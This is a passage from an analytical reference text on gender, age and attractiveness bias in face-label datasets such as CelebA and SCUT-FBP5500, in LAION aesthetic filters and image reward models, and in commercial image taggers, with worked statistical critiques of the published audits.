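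### Would other people have given the same labels?

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA pictures. The two disagreed about "Attractive" on 377 pictures, when labelling by coin toss would have produced about 500 disagreements. They disagreed on 181 pictures for "Heavy Makeup", 169 for "Young", 23 for "Male" and 3 for "Eyeglasses".

CelebA's own labels are more consistent than this. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images that were copies of the same photograph, differing only in brightness or other edits. The two copies had opposite labels for "Attractive" in 482 pairs, or 9.5%. Random labels with the same share of positives would have disagreed in about 2,500 pairs, so the inconsistency is 482/2,500, or 0.19, where 1 means pure chance. The same ratio is 0.10 for "Young" and 0.005 for "Male".

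These results are consistent with each other if the company's labellers shared a taste that other people only partly share, or if one person labelled all the pictures of a given celebrity. In either case, the label records a fairly stable opinion held by a small group, though that opinion overlaps with wider preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) examined HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. Of all the facial labels in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of part of CelebA, "Attractive" was the best predictor of HPSv3's scores.

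Random labelling mistakes usually make a real pattern harder to see, and they cannot create a difference between women and men if they are equally common for both. They are a serious problem when a comparison depends on very few pictures, as one of Park and He's comparisons does.

### Which features went with the label

Park and He designed their audit to find out whether women had to meet narrower conditions than men to be called attractive. They began by looking at which of the other 39 labels tend to occur together. For each pair of labels $a$ and $b$ they calculated the correlation $r_{ab}$ and turned it into a distance,

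$$d_{ab} = \frac{1 - r_{ab}}{2},$$

which is 0 for labels that always occur together and 1 for labels that are perfect opposites. A program then merged the closest labels step by step into clusters. Park and He settled on seven, because a larger number made the clusters only slightly more compact.

Two of the clusters contain 30 of the 39 labels. One has 16, including "Young", "Heavy Makeup", "Wearing Lipstick", "Wearing Earrings", "Smiling" and "No Beard". The other has 14, including "Gray Hair", "Receding Hairline", "Double Chin", "Goatee", "Mustache", "Wearing Necktie" and "Male".

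This division closely resembles the one Goffman and Sontag described, but biology accounts for some of it, since men grow beards and go bald. Make-up also links the labels in the first cluster more strongly than youth does. Lipstick and heavy make-up have a correlation of 0.80, while "Young" has a correlation of only about 0.25 with either.

Park and He then calculated what share of each cluster's labels a picture had, and assigned the picture to the cluster with the highest share. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of being called attractive varied across clusters for women and for men.

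Logistic regression works with odds. If $p$ is the probability that a picture has the label, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the model builds up their logarithm from separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_k + M(\gamma + \delta_k).$$

Here $k$ is the cluster, and $M$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. The youthful, made-up cluster is the baseline, so its $\beta_k$ and $\delta_k$ are zero. For every other cluster, $\beta_k$ is the change from the baseline for women, and $\delta_k$ is men's change minus women's.

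For women in the youthful cluster, the log-odds are 1.081, which gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.081}} = 0.747.$$

For women in the ageing and facial-hair cluster, the model subtracts 3.854, which lowers the log-odds to −2.773 and the probability to 0.059. Men in the youthful cluster have log-odds of 1.081 − 2.008 = −0.927 and a probability of 0.284. For men in the ageing and facial-hair cluster, the model subtracts 3.854 from −0.927 and adds 2.571, which gives log-odds of −2.210 and a probability of 0.099.

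Women's chances therefore fall by 69 percentage points and men's by 18 or 19. Comparing percentage points exaggerates the difference, because men's chances started at 28% and could not have fallen by 69 points. Comparing odds avoids this problem. Women's odds in the ageing cluster are about one forty-seventh of their odds in the youthful one, while men's are a little over a quarter. The factor by which the odds fall is about 13 times as large for women (95% confidence interval 6 to 28).

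The same formula gives the probabilities for all seven clusters:

| Main features of the cluster | Number of labels in it | Women called attractive | Men called attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up and smiling | 16 | 75% | 28% |
| Brown hair and a fringe | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Pale skin | 1 | 78% | 50% |
| Narrow eyes and blurred pictures | 2 | 27% | 10% |
| Black or straight hair and bushy eyebrows | 3 | 64% | 39% |
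| Ageing, facial hair and neckties | 14 | 6% | 10% |
| Hats | 1 | 35% | 14% |

Women are more likely than men to be labelled attractive in every cluster except the one for ageing and facial hair. Their advantage is unusually large in the youthful cluster, so their odds fall more than men's between that cluster and any other. The difference is a factor of 2.1 to 3.3 even in clusters unrelated to age. A hat or a blurred picture, for example, reduces women's odds more than men's. A two- or threefold difference in the ageing cluster would therefore be unremarkable, and only the excess over that could reflect something particular to that cluster.

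### How many older women were there?

Park and He do not say how many pictures of women the ageing cluster contained, but their results imply a number. The calculation below is this reference's own.

The regression has a separate term for every combination of cluster and gender, so its probabilities simply equal the observed shares. For women in the ageing cluster the log-odds of −2.773 correspond to odds of 1 to 16. If $a$ pictures had the label, then $16a$ did not. The standard error of a difference in log-odds depends on these counts. Its square is the sum of the reciprocals of the number of positive and negative pictures in the two groups compared. The youthful cluster is so large that its share of this sum is negligible. Park and He report a standard error of 0.390, so

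$$0.390^2 \approx \frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{16a} = \frac{17}{16a}, \qquad a \approx \frac{17}{16 \times 0.152} \approx 7.$$

That means 7 of the 119 pictures have the label and 112 do not. The result checks out, since 7/119 is 0.059 and $\sqrt{1/7 + 1/112}$ is 0.390.

The most striking number in the study comes from about 119 pictures in a collection of more than 200,000. The confidence interval, from 6 to 28, reflects the small count but was calculated as if every picture were independent. CelebA has about 20 pictures of each person, so the 119 pictures could show far fewer than 119 women, and the seven with the label might show only two or three people.

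Park and He knew there was a problem with this estimate. They calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how much a term's overlap with other terms in the model increases the uncertainty of its estimate. Most of their terms had factors below 10, but the ageing cluster and its interaction with "Male" had factors of 136 and 138. These two terms differ only for the women in the cluster, and there were hardly any, so the model could barely separate their effects.

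Park and He then repeated the clustering without the "Male" label, in case including it had pushed women out of the ageing cluster. This helped very little, as only 255 of the 21,030 pictures in the new ageing cluster were of women, and the inflation factors were still 76 and 78. The direction of the result stayed the same. They also removed the two ageing terms from the regression, and the remaining estimates changed little. This supports the results for the other clusters but doesn't test whether the ageing result is right.

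Women are scarce in the ageing cluster largely because of how Park and He assigned pictures to clusters. A woman with grey hair, glasses and bags under her eyes has three of the 14 labels in the ageing cluster, a score of 0.21. If she is also smiling and wearing lipstick and earrings, those three labels and the one for having no beard give her at least four of the 16 in the youthful cluster, a score of 0.25, so the program puts her there. A woman usually needs several ageing labels and very few for make-up, jewellery or smiling to be placed in the ageing cluster. The comparison is therefore not between younger and older women. Many older women are probably in the youthful cluster, where their labels contribute to the 75%.

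Labelling mistakes could also distort counts this small. If each label for "Attractive" had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 9.5% of the duplicate pairs would disagree, which is what Wu and colleagues found. The same error rate would give about six false positives among 112 to 119 pictures, so nearly all of the seven positive labels could be mistakes. The true rate for these women would then be even lower than 6%, and the asymmetry larger.

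Mistakes about gender, by contrast, would make the drop look larger than it is. Wu and colleagues checked 563 pictures that CelebA labels as women and found one man. At that rate, the roughly 118,000 pictures labelled as women would include about 200 of men, though the real number could be a handful or over a thousand because the estimate depends on a single picture. Any of these men with a beard or a bald head would probably be in the ageing cluster. If all 119 "women" in that cluster were men, about 12 would be expected to have the "attractive" label, given the men's rate of 9.9%. The actual number, seven, is lower but well within the range of chance. In the worst case, the drop from 75% to 6% could result from comparing women with men. Somebody could settle this in half an hour by looking at the 119 pictures.

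### What the classifiers learned

Park and He next trained a model to predict "Attractive" from the other 39 labels, without using the pictures. They used XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. On 40,520 pictures kept aside for testing, the model's predictions matched CelebA's label 79% of the time.

This result is surprisingly good, because CelebA's creators reached 78 to 81% in 2015 with networks that did use the pictures, according to *Server, server in the cloud*. That paper concluded from a chart of how often labels occur together that "Attractive" was largely independent of the other labels. Park and He's model shows otherwise, because it predicts "Attractive" from a combination of those labels about as well as the early networks did. The model had learned the preferences of CelebA's particular group of labellers, and it agreed with them more often than Wu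 and colleagues' two annotators agreed with each other (62%).

*Server, server in the cloud* also warned of "computational ageism", in which programs use youth as a substitute for beauty because youth is easier to detect. In its experiments, a simple network reached 78% accuracy on "Young" but only about 51% on "Attractive". This comparison is weaker than it looks because about three-quarters of the CelebA pictures in Wu and colleagues' duplicate pairs have the label "Young", so a program that always answered "yes" would do nearly as well as the simple network. A larger network, already trained on ImageNet, reached 76% on "Attractive".

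To see what their model relied on, Park and He used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into a contribution from each label. "Young", "Wearing Lipstick", "Heavy Makeup", "Smiling" and "Oval Face" generally raised the prediction. "Chubby", "Double Chin", "Eyeglasses", "Gray Hair", "Receding Hairline" and "Male" lowered it.

They also trained separate models for women and for men:

- Smiling, lipstick and an oval face generally raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men.
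- Heavy make-up raised it for both.
- "Chubby" and "Receding Hairline" lowered it for women, but were neutral or slightly favourable for men.
- A double chin and glasses lowered it more consistently for women.

These results are better evidence of different standards than the ageing cluster, because they don't depend on assigning each picture to a single group. They are still limited, because SHAP measures each contribution relative to the model's average prediction, which is much higher for the model trained on women. The estimates for some labels may also depend on a small number of odd or wrongly labelled pictures, since very few of the men in the training data wear lipstick and few of the women have receding hairlines.

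The regression and the classifiers give different results for pale skin. In the regression, being in the pale-skin cluster added 0.914 to men's log-odds of being labelled attractive and 0.180 to women's. In the separate classifiers, pale skin mostly raised the prediction for women, while its effect for men was smaller and mixed. Park and He caution that the two methods measure different things.

The rule for assigning pictures to clusters probably explains part of the mismatch. "Pale Skin" is a cluster of one label, so a picture with that label scores the maximum of 1 and is assigned to it almost regardless of what else the picture shows. The regression then compares pale men of all kinds with the unusual group of men in the youthful cluster, whereas SHAP is meant to separate pale skin from the other labels. The label is also one of the least reliable in CelebA, with only "Blurry" and "Pointy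 Nose" less consistent across Wu and colleagues' duplicate pairs. Neither result is a safe basis for conclusions about skin colour.

The last part of the audit used the image classifier described earlier, which learned to predict "Attractive" from the pictures. Park and He divided the test pictures into four groups by the labels "Young" and "Male" and took the 64 highest-scoring pictures from each. They used Grad-CAM to produce heat maps of the areas that most affected each score, and averaged the maps within each group.

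The maps for young women highlighted the centre of the face, around the nose and mouth, and those for older women were similar. Young men's maps had two bright areas, at the forehead and the mouth, and older men's were brightest at the top of the forehead.

The heat maps can't show that the model scored women on their features and older men on their hairlines. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who used the same method on CelebA in *Attention IoU*, explain that such maps show only which parts of a picture influence a model's output, not the shape, colour or texture it responds to. A bright forehead on a map could reflect hair, wrinkles, skin tone or lighting. The maps also cover only the highest-scoring pictures, and Park and He present them as exploratory.

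The thirteenfold difference should be set aside because it depends on too few pictures, some of which may not show women, and because the cluster mixes ageing with beards and neckties. The evidence is secure that women received the "attractive" label far more often than men, and that the features associated with it differ between women and men, with make-up and smiling counting more in women's favour. The evidence that signs of weight count more against women is reasonable, though it comes from one method.

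None of this shows that the labels contain a double standard of ageing specifically. CelebA labels every picture as young or not, so a much simpler test, with no clustering, would be to compare the share labelled "Attractive" among young women, older women, young men and older men. Park and He used these four groups for their heat maps but did not report the shares. The "Young" label is itself an opinion and depends partly on make-up, but the comparison would include thousands of older women.

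### Scores from sixty volunteers

CelebA's yes-or-no label is crude. Other researchers have collected scores instead, so that a model can learn degrees of attractiveness. *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) contains 5,500 front-view pictures of faces with neutral expressions. They show 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, 750 white women and 750 white men, aged 15 to 60. Sixty volunteers scored each face from 1 to 5, and the average became its label.

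Liang and colleagues' quality control was much better than CelebA's, or at least much better documented. They showed volunteers about a tenth of the faces twice without warning, and made them rescore those faces if their two sets of scores did not match well enough. Ratings correlated at between 0.77 and 0.79 among female raters, male raters and all raters together. For new faces, the predictions of a network trained on these ratings correlated at about 0.90 with the volunteers' ratings.

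The volunteers were aged 18 to 27, with an average age of 21.6, and some of the people they judged were old enough to be their parents. As with CelebA, the labels record what young adults find attractive, and adding more volunteers of the same age would not change that.

*Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025) contrasts this set with MEBeauty, in which about 300 people from varied cultural backgrounds scored 2,550 faces from six ethnic groups. The choice of set strongly affects the models trained on it. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) scored the same computer-generated faces with three models, one trained on each of these two sets and one on CelebA. The models' scores correlated with one another at only 0.41 to 0.51.

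The labellers did not agree on which gender was more attractive. The model based on MEBeauty rated women's faces 0.92 standard deviations higher than men's, and the one based on CelebA rated them 0.45 higher. The model based on SCUT-FBP5500 rated men's faces slightly higher, by 0.15.

One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues had volunteers rate Asian women, Asian men, white women and white men in four separate batches. Someone who has just seen a hundred men will tend to compare the next man with those men, which removes much of the difference between the sexes' scores before any model is trained on them. A labelling procedure can therefore hide a gender gap.

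Researchers now use models trained on attractiveness labels to measure other models. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, estimated the attractiveness of 56,000 generated faces with a combination of models trained on CelebA, SCUT-FBP5500 and a third collection. They found that the combination worked better on generated faces than any single model. Averaging should reduce the effect of quirks in each set of labels, but it can't remove a preference that all the labellers shared.

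### When models apply the labels

Paying people to label hundreds of thousands of faces is expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. *MAAD-Face* (2020) used classifiers to label a collection larger than CelebA automatically, producing 15 times as many labels. A classifier trained on one group's opinions can apply them in this way to millions of pictures that the group never saw. *MAAD-Face* also checked a sample of CelebA's labels by hand and judged 85% of them correct.

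General-purpose models that accept both images and text have made labelling pictures without human annotators easier still. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024) asked one such model, LLaVA-NeXT, a yes-or-no question for each of the 40 labels on 1,000 CelebA pictures. All 40,000 answers cost about $4, compared with quoted prices of $530 to $2,420 for human annotators.

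The model matched CelebA on 79.5% of all labels, but on only 591 of the 1,000 pictures for "Attractive". Two reviewers checked the disagreements and chose the original label 298 times and the model's 111 times. For "Young", the model matched on 871 pictures, and the reviewers preferred its answer in 91 of the other 129. For pale skin, it matched on only 226, far fewer than by guessing, so the model and CelebA's labellers must have applied the term differently.

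The model therefore estimated apparent age fairly well but was a poor substitute for CelebA's labellers on beauty. But its 59% agreement is only slightly below the 62% between Wu and colleagues' two human annotators. Agreement is low partly because there is no single right answer to whether a face is attractive.

Some teams still prefer human labellers. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) used 66 trained, paid annotators, with at least three labelling each picture, and kept the majority answer. It also compared the results with labels from language models. Having three people label each picture reduces accidental errors, and a record of who gave each label lets researchers look for shared preferences later.

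Newer commercial models come closer to human taste. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, had versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rate 102 photographs from 1 to 7 and compared the results with ratings from 2,513 people. All the researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice, which they declare as a conflict of interest. Except for Grok, the models ranked the faces much as the average person did, with correlations of about 0.75. Their average ratings were higher, at 4.4 to 5.2, compared with 3.0 from people.

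The models rated women and men more equally than people did, but lowered their ratings for age almost as much. People rated men's faces 0.65 points below women's, while the gap in the models' ratings was between 0.1 and 0.2 points. People's ratings also fell by about 0.04 points for each year of a face's age, or 0.8 points over 20 years. Grandas and colleagues could not distinguish the decline in three of the four models from the human one, and Grok's was slightly smaller. A developer who replaced human labellers with these models would remove most of the gap between women and men but keep nearly all of the penalty for age. The study gives one rate of decline for women's and men's faces together, and most of the people in its photographs were in their twenties or thirties, so it doesn't show whether the models mark down older women more than older men.

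## Do automatic quality filters favour images of women and of conventional beauty?

The labels in CelebA and the scores in SCUT-FBP5500 apply only to faces, but developers of image generators also use aesthetic predictors, which score pictures of any subject for their likely appeal. Many pictures on the web are product shots, logos and blurred snapshots, and a generator trained on all of them will tend to produce similar ones. Because nobody can sort billions of pictures by hand, developers collect ratings for a small number, train a predictor on those ratings, and discard the pictures that score below a chosen threshold.

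### How the LAION-Aesthetics predictor works

The best-documented predictor comes from LAION. Its founder, Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, described a model that estimates how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor doesn't process the picture itself. It takes the numbers $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in the picture's CLIP embedding, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

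$$s = b + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_n e_n.$$

Training sets the weights so that $s$ comes close to the ratings people gave. Schuhmann also tried more complicated models, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. He kept the simple one because he preferred the pictures it ranked highest in LAION-5B.

With a formula this simple, the difference in average score between pictures of women and pictures of men depends only on their average embeddings:

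$$\bar{s}_{\text{women}} - \bar{s}_{\text{men}} = \sum_i w_i \left(\bar{e}_{i,\text{women}} - \bar{e}_{i,\text{men}}\right).$$

CLIP learned from captions that often mention gender, so its average embeddings for images of women and images of men will differ. Unless those differences happen to cancel out when the predictor weights them, it will give one group a higher average score, even though nobody asked the raters to compare women with men.

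Schuhmann applied the predictor to the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions, and published a subset for each of several thresholds:

| Minimum score | Images left | Share of the English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 billion | 100% |
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the subset of images that scored 5 or more. Researchers often use the much smaller subset that scored 6.5 or more for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on selected images).

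### Which captions pass the filter

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions in the 6.5 subset with those in the whole 4.5 subset. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that Girrbach and colleagues applied to topics. For a term $t$ in a caption, it equals

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t, \text{kept}) = \log\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid t)}{P(\text{kept})}.$$

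This measure compares the rate at which pictures pass the filter when their captions contain the term with the rate for all pictures. A negative value means pictures with the term pass less often than average.

The terms "Latino", "Latina" and their variants, for example, had a PMI of −0.95. Taylor and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used. Pictures with these terms passed $e^{-0.95} = 0.39$ times as often as the average picture if the logarithm was natural, or $2^{-0.95} = 0.52$ times as often if it was base 2. The 6.5 subset contained only 26 such pictures, compared with about 67 expected by chance in the first case and about 50 in the second.

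"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms tested, and appeared in 15,706 of the captions that passed, or about 2.5%. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often than expected by chance. The counts for LGBTQ+ terms are tiny, with "gay" or "gays" in 102 of the captions that passed, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "non-binary" in none.

Some of the other terms probably don't measure what they seem to. "White" also had a PMI of −0.95, and 9,617 captions containing it passed. Those figures imply that between 36 and 48 million captions in the 4.5 subset contain the word. Most of them presumably describe white shirts, walls and backgrounds rather than white people.

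A small difference in average score also has a larger effect on which pictures pass when the threshold is very high. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that pictures of women score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than other pictures. At a threshold that keeps 25% of the other pictures, a picture of a woman would be about 13% more likely to pass. At one that keeps 0.026%, it would be about 44% more likely. The tilt towards women was therefore probably much weaker in the pictures that trained the first Stable Diffusion than in the 6.5 subset. The audit also can't measure the effect of the cut at 4.5, which had already removed about half of the English-captioned images.

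### Whose ratings trained it

Taylor and colleagues pieced together the predictor's history from public posts, code, data and an unlisted YouTube video. Schuhmann had combined three sets of rated pictures:

- AVA contains 255,530 photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest, collected between 2002 and 2012. Each has about 210 ratings on average.
- Simulacra Aesthetic Captions contains 146,372 computer-generated pictures, rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active people supplied 87% of the ratings.
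- LAION-Logos contains 26,730 pictures from LAION-5B, rated by 18 volunteers.

Schuhmann averaged each picture's ratings and used every picture once, so a generated image rated by one enthusiast counted as much as a photograph with 200 votes. At most 312 people determined the scores for 40% of the training pictures.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reflects the tastes of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and especially those of Schuhmann, who chose the model and the mix of data by his own judgement. The evidence about Schuhmann's role is good because he described these choices himself, but the evidence about the raters is weaker. According to the notes to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, its raters were probably mostly American and European, but nobody surveyed them. If most of the raters in all three sets were young men, that could help explain a preference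 for pictures of women, but the records don't establish their age or gender.

The contest votes may have introduced a different bias. Members of dpchallenge.com voted on how well a photograph suited a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A predictor trained on those scores may mark down grim pictures of any subject. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found women over-represented among the happy faces in LAION-5B, so a preference for cheerful pictures could indirectly favour women.

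### Women, or portraits?

Taylor and colleagues interpret the caption results as a "male gaze", following the critic John Berger's argument that Western painters portrayed women to flatter a spectator they assumed was a man. The results are compatible with that reading but support it only weakly, because a caption containing "woman" may belong to a picture of a model, a surgeon or a grandmother. The audit did not record how old or conventionally attractive the women looked.

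The tilt may have more to do with the kinds of pictures whose captions mention women. The 25 most common websites in the 4.5 subset are mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. In the 6.5 subset, sites where artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are much more prominent. If "portrait of a woman" is a common title on those sites, women's share would rise simply because the filter scores art and photography higher than product listings. Comparing captions that mention women with captions that mention men within each website would be a fairly simple way to check.

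Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art, where the genre of each work is known:

| Genre | Works | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

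Portraits score well, but so do pictures of streets and mountains. Only three of the 1,923 nudes reached 6.5, which fits poorly with the male-gaze reading because Berger's argument was largely about nudes. Style could explain some of the low scores, since the collection is mainly modern art and the predictor also gave low scores to Cubism and other less realistic styles. A preference for realistic, photograph-like pictures explains more of these results than a preference for women does, and about 60% of the predictor's training pictures were photographs.

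The most direct evidence about age comes from a different type of filter. Developers often discard pictures that seem not to match their captions, judging the match by how close the CLIP embeddings of the two are. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined this method on CommonPool, a large collection of web images used for research. The filter excluded data relating to older women, younger men and LGBTQ+ people at higher rates. The age pattern is almost exactly the film industry's, although the filter doesn't measure beauty. One possible reason is that CLIP learned from captions in which "woman" usually accompanied a younger face and "man" an older one, so other pairings score as poor matches. The groups in the audit were inferred, however, so errors in guessing age or gender could affect the result.

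Filters with other purposes can favour images of men instead. OpenAI found that removing sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data reduced captions mentioning women more than captions mentioning men.

### Reward models

An aesthetic predictor learns from ratings of single pictures. A reward model learns from choices. People see two or more generated pictures, usually made from the same prompt, and pick or rank them, and the model learns to give each picture a score $r$ that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers picture A to picture B is

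$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose two portraits are equally sharp and fit the prompt equally well, but people choose the better-looking face 60% of the time. To predict this rate correctly, the preference model must score that face higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. It then adds the same bonus to other faces of that kind. Developers use these scores to choose among finished pictures, compare generators and fine-tune them, so the bonus can influence a generator even when its original training pictures were balanced.

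In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and then rate each face's attractiveness. The participants believed that all the faces were computer-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when told to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the order they had already chosen.

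The researchers then tested whether scoring models had the same preference. They took 100 celebrity photographs and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken each of CelebA's 40 features, one at a time, which produced 16,000 pictures. The table gives the three features whose edits correlated most strongly with each model's scores:

| Model | What it learned from | Strongest correlations |
|---|---|---|
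| PickScore | Choices between images | Attractive 0.64, Young 0.56, Oval Face 0.55 |
| HPSv2.1 | Choices between images | Attractive 0.68, Chubby −0.58, Oval Face 0.49 |
| HPSv3 | Choices between images | Attractive 0.52, Oval Face 0.47, Chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | Choices between images | Attractive 0.49, Pointy Nose 0.49, Chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | Choices between images | Narrow Eyes −0.39, Wearing Necklace −0.34, Bushy Eyebrows 0.32 |
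| LAION-Aesthetics | Ratings of single images | Blond Hair 0.37, Pointy Nose 0.35, Wearing Earrings 0.34 |
| CLIP | Web captions | Heavy Makeup −0.33, Bushy Eyebrows 0.33, Wearing Lipstick −0.31 |

Four of the five reward models responded most strongly to "Attractive", and three of those four clearly marked down "Chubby". ImageReward was the exception, perhaps because instructions to judge accuracy, fidelity and harmlessness drew its annotators' attention away from looks.

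The LAION predictor's next two features were arched eyebrows (0.32) and moustaches (−0.31). All five tend to separate women from men in celebrity photographs, although Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern. The predictor seems to favour feminine features somewhat without strongly preferring attractive faces, which fits the caption audit fairly well. The way the ratings were collected may explain this. The face is one of the few things that differ when someone compares two portraits made from the same prompt, but subject and style probably matter far more when someone rates a mixture of harbours, logos and portraits.

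### Could editing have caused the result?

Testing these filters with edited pictures can give misleading results. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the skin lighter or darker in 210 real face photographs. The LAION predictor and PickScore tended to score the unaltered photographs higher than either the lighter or the darker versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered scores by a similar amount, so the penalty was for altering the photograph rather than for a particular skin tone. The LAION predictor had seemed to favour darker skin strongly on computer-generated faces, but on the real photographs it favoured lighter skin very slightly.

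Xu did not test age or attractiveness, and a penalty for altered images wouldn't by itself explain the results for "Attractive", because scores rose when Mannering and colleagues edited that feature in one direction and fell when they edited it in the other. The editing program might still have made faces more attractive more cleanly than it made them less attractive. To rule this out, Mannering and colleagues tested unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because its training data included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the volunteers' ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 and the "Attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. This moderate correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, but editing can't have produced it.

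### What happens when a generator follows the scores

If a reward model favours certain traits, pictures optimised for its score should shift towards those traits. Mannering and colleagues tested this on 300 faces with ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts its starting noise to raise the finished picture's score, here given by HPSv2.1. Most faces kept their apparent gender, but 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed became younger.

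Raising the scores could even override the prompt. When the generator PixArt-α was prompted for "a photo of an unattractive face", its pictures had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After ReNO raised their HPSv2.1 scores, the average was 0.87. The attractiveness predictor was trained on CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, so a high value means that a face fits the tastes of the people who labelled those datasets. CelebA's labellers marked women as "Attractive" far more often than men, so some of the increase may come from male faces turning into female ones.

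Other reward models shift images from women to men, so a preference for women is not a general property of reward models. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO on pictures of people in 15 occupations, with prompts that didn't mention gender. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women became men, and with CLIP, more than 26% did. This is consistent with the face-editing results, in which CLIP gave lower scores to make-up and lipstick, and ImageReward gave lower scores to necklaces.

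Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that optimising for some scores sexualises women. They used prompts that did not ask for sexual content, such as one for a full-body photo of a woman holding a book. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of pictures that software classified as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Together, these studies are good evidence that several widely used reward models score attractive faces higher, and reasonable evidence that some score younger faces higher. Neither study tested for a double standard of ageing. Scoring unedited photographs of women and men of known age, such as those in APPA-REAL, would test for one directly.

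### How much developers disclose

LAION published its predictor, its thresholds and most of its training data, so outsiders could audit it. Even so, Taylor and colleagues had to search LAION's chat server to find the video that led them to LAION-Logos. Later developers have often been less open. Stability AI's documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data, without describing the filters. This makes it hard to tell whether filtering explains any difference between how it and version 2.1 depict people. For FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, the European Open Source AI Index found neither a list of data sources nor any training code.

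The company Krea is an exception. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that filtering by aesthetic score "introduces implicit biases", for example by discarding deliberate blur. They use such scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, and don't show the model high-scoring pictures more often. Human taste still influences the model later, through a small set of hand-picked pictures and a stage of training on people's preferences. Lee and colleagues do not report how any of these steps affects the mix of ages and genders in the data.

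Training on preferences is now common. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of all 18 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on a popular image-generation leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been trained on preferences in some form and three had not. The documentation was unclear for the other five, including four versions of FLUX.

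## Do recognition systems treat people differently by beauty, youth and gender?

A recognition system is a model that labels, scores, describes or judges an existing image. It can affect the people pictured directly, whereas aesthetic predictors and reward models affect them through the pictures that developers keep or reward. A recognition system may tag a politician's portrait, assign a gender to a face, or answer a question about whether a stranger looks competent. Researchers have audited all three uses, though mostly with different models and pictures.

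### Tags for politicians

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested commercial image-tagging services on photographs of members of the United States Congress and many images the same politicians had posted on Twitter. Members of Congress suit this test because the women and men hold the same job and sit for the same kind of official portrait. Images of women received about three times as many labels about physical appearance as images of men.

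Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best* gives two examples from Google's tagger. The tagger labelled Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair". Its labels for Senator Steve Daines included "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson".

"Television presenter" is wrong, but "smiling" and "black hair" may well be right. GESIS's *New publication shows gender bias in image recognition systems*, a notice from a German social science institute, explains that labels can be correct and biased at the same time, because a tagger reports only a few of the many labels that would be true. To test for this, a researcher would compare two probabilities:

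$$P(\text{tagged "smiling"} \mid \text{smiling woman}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{tagged "smiling"} \mid \text{smiling man}).$$

If women in Congress only smile more in their portraits, the tagger will be equally likely to tag a smiling woman and a smiling man as smiling, even though women receive the tag more often. If it is more likely to tag the smiling woman, it is selecting different facts about women and men. The threefold difference in appearance labels mixes both effects. People checked the labels for accuracy, which rules out more frequent mistakes about women as the explanation but does not separate the two effects.

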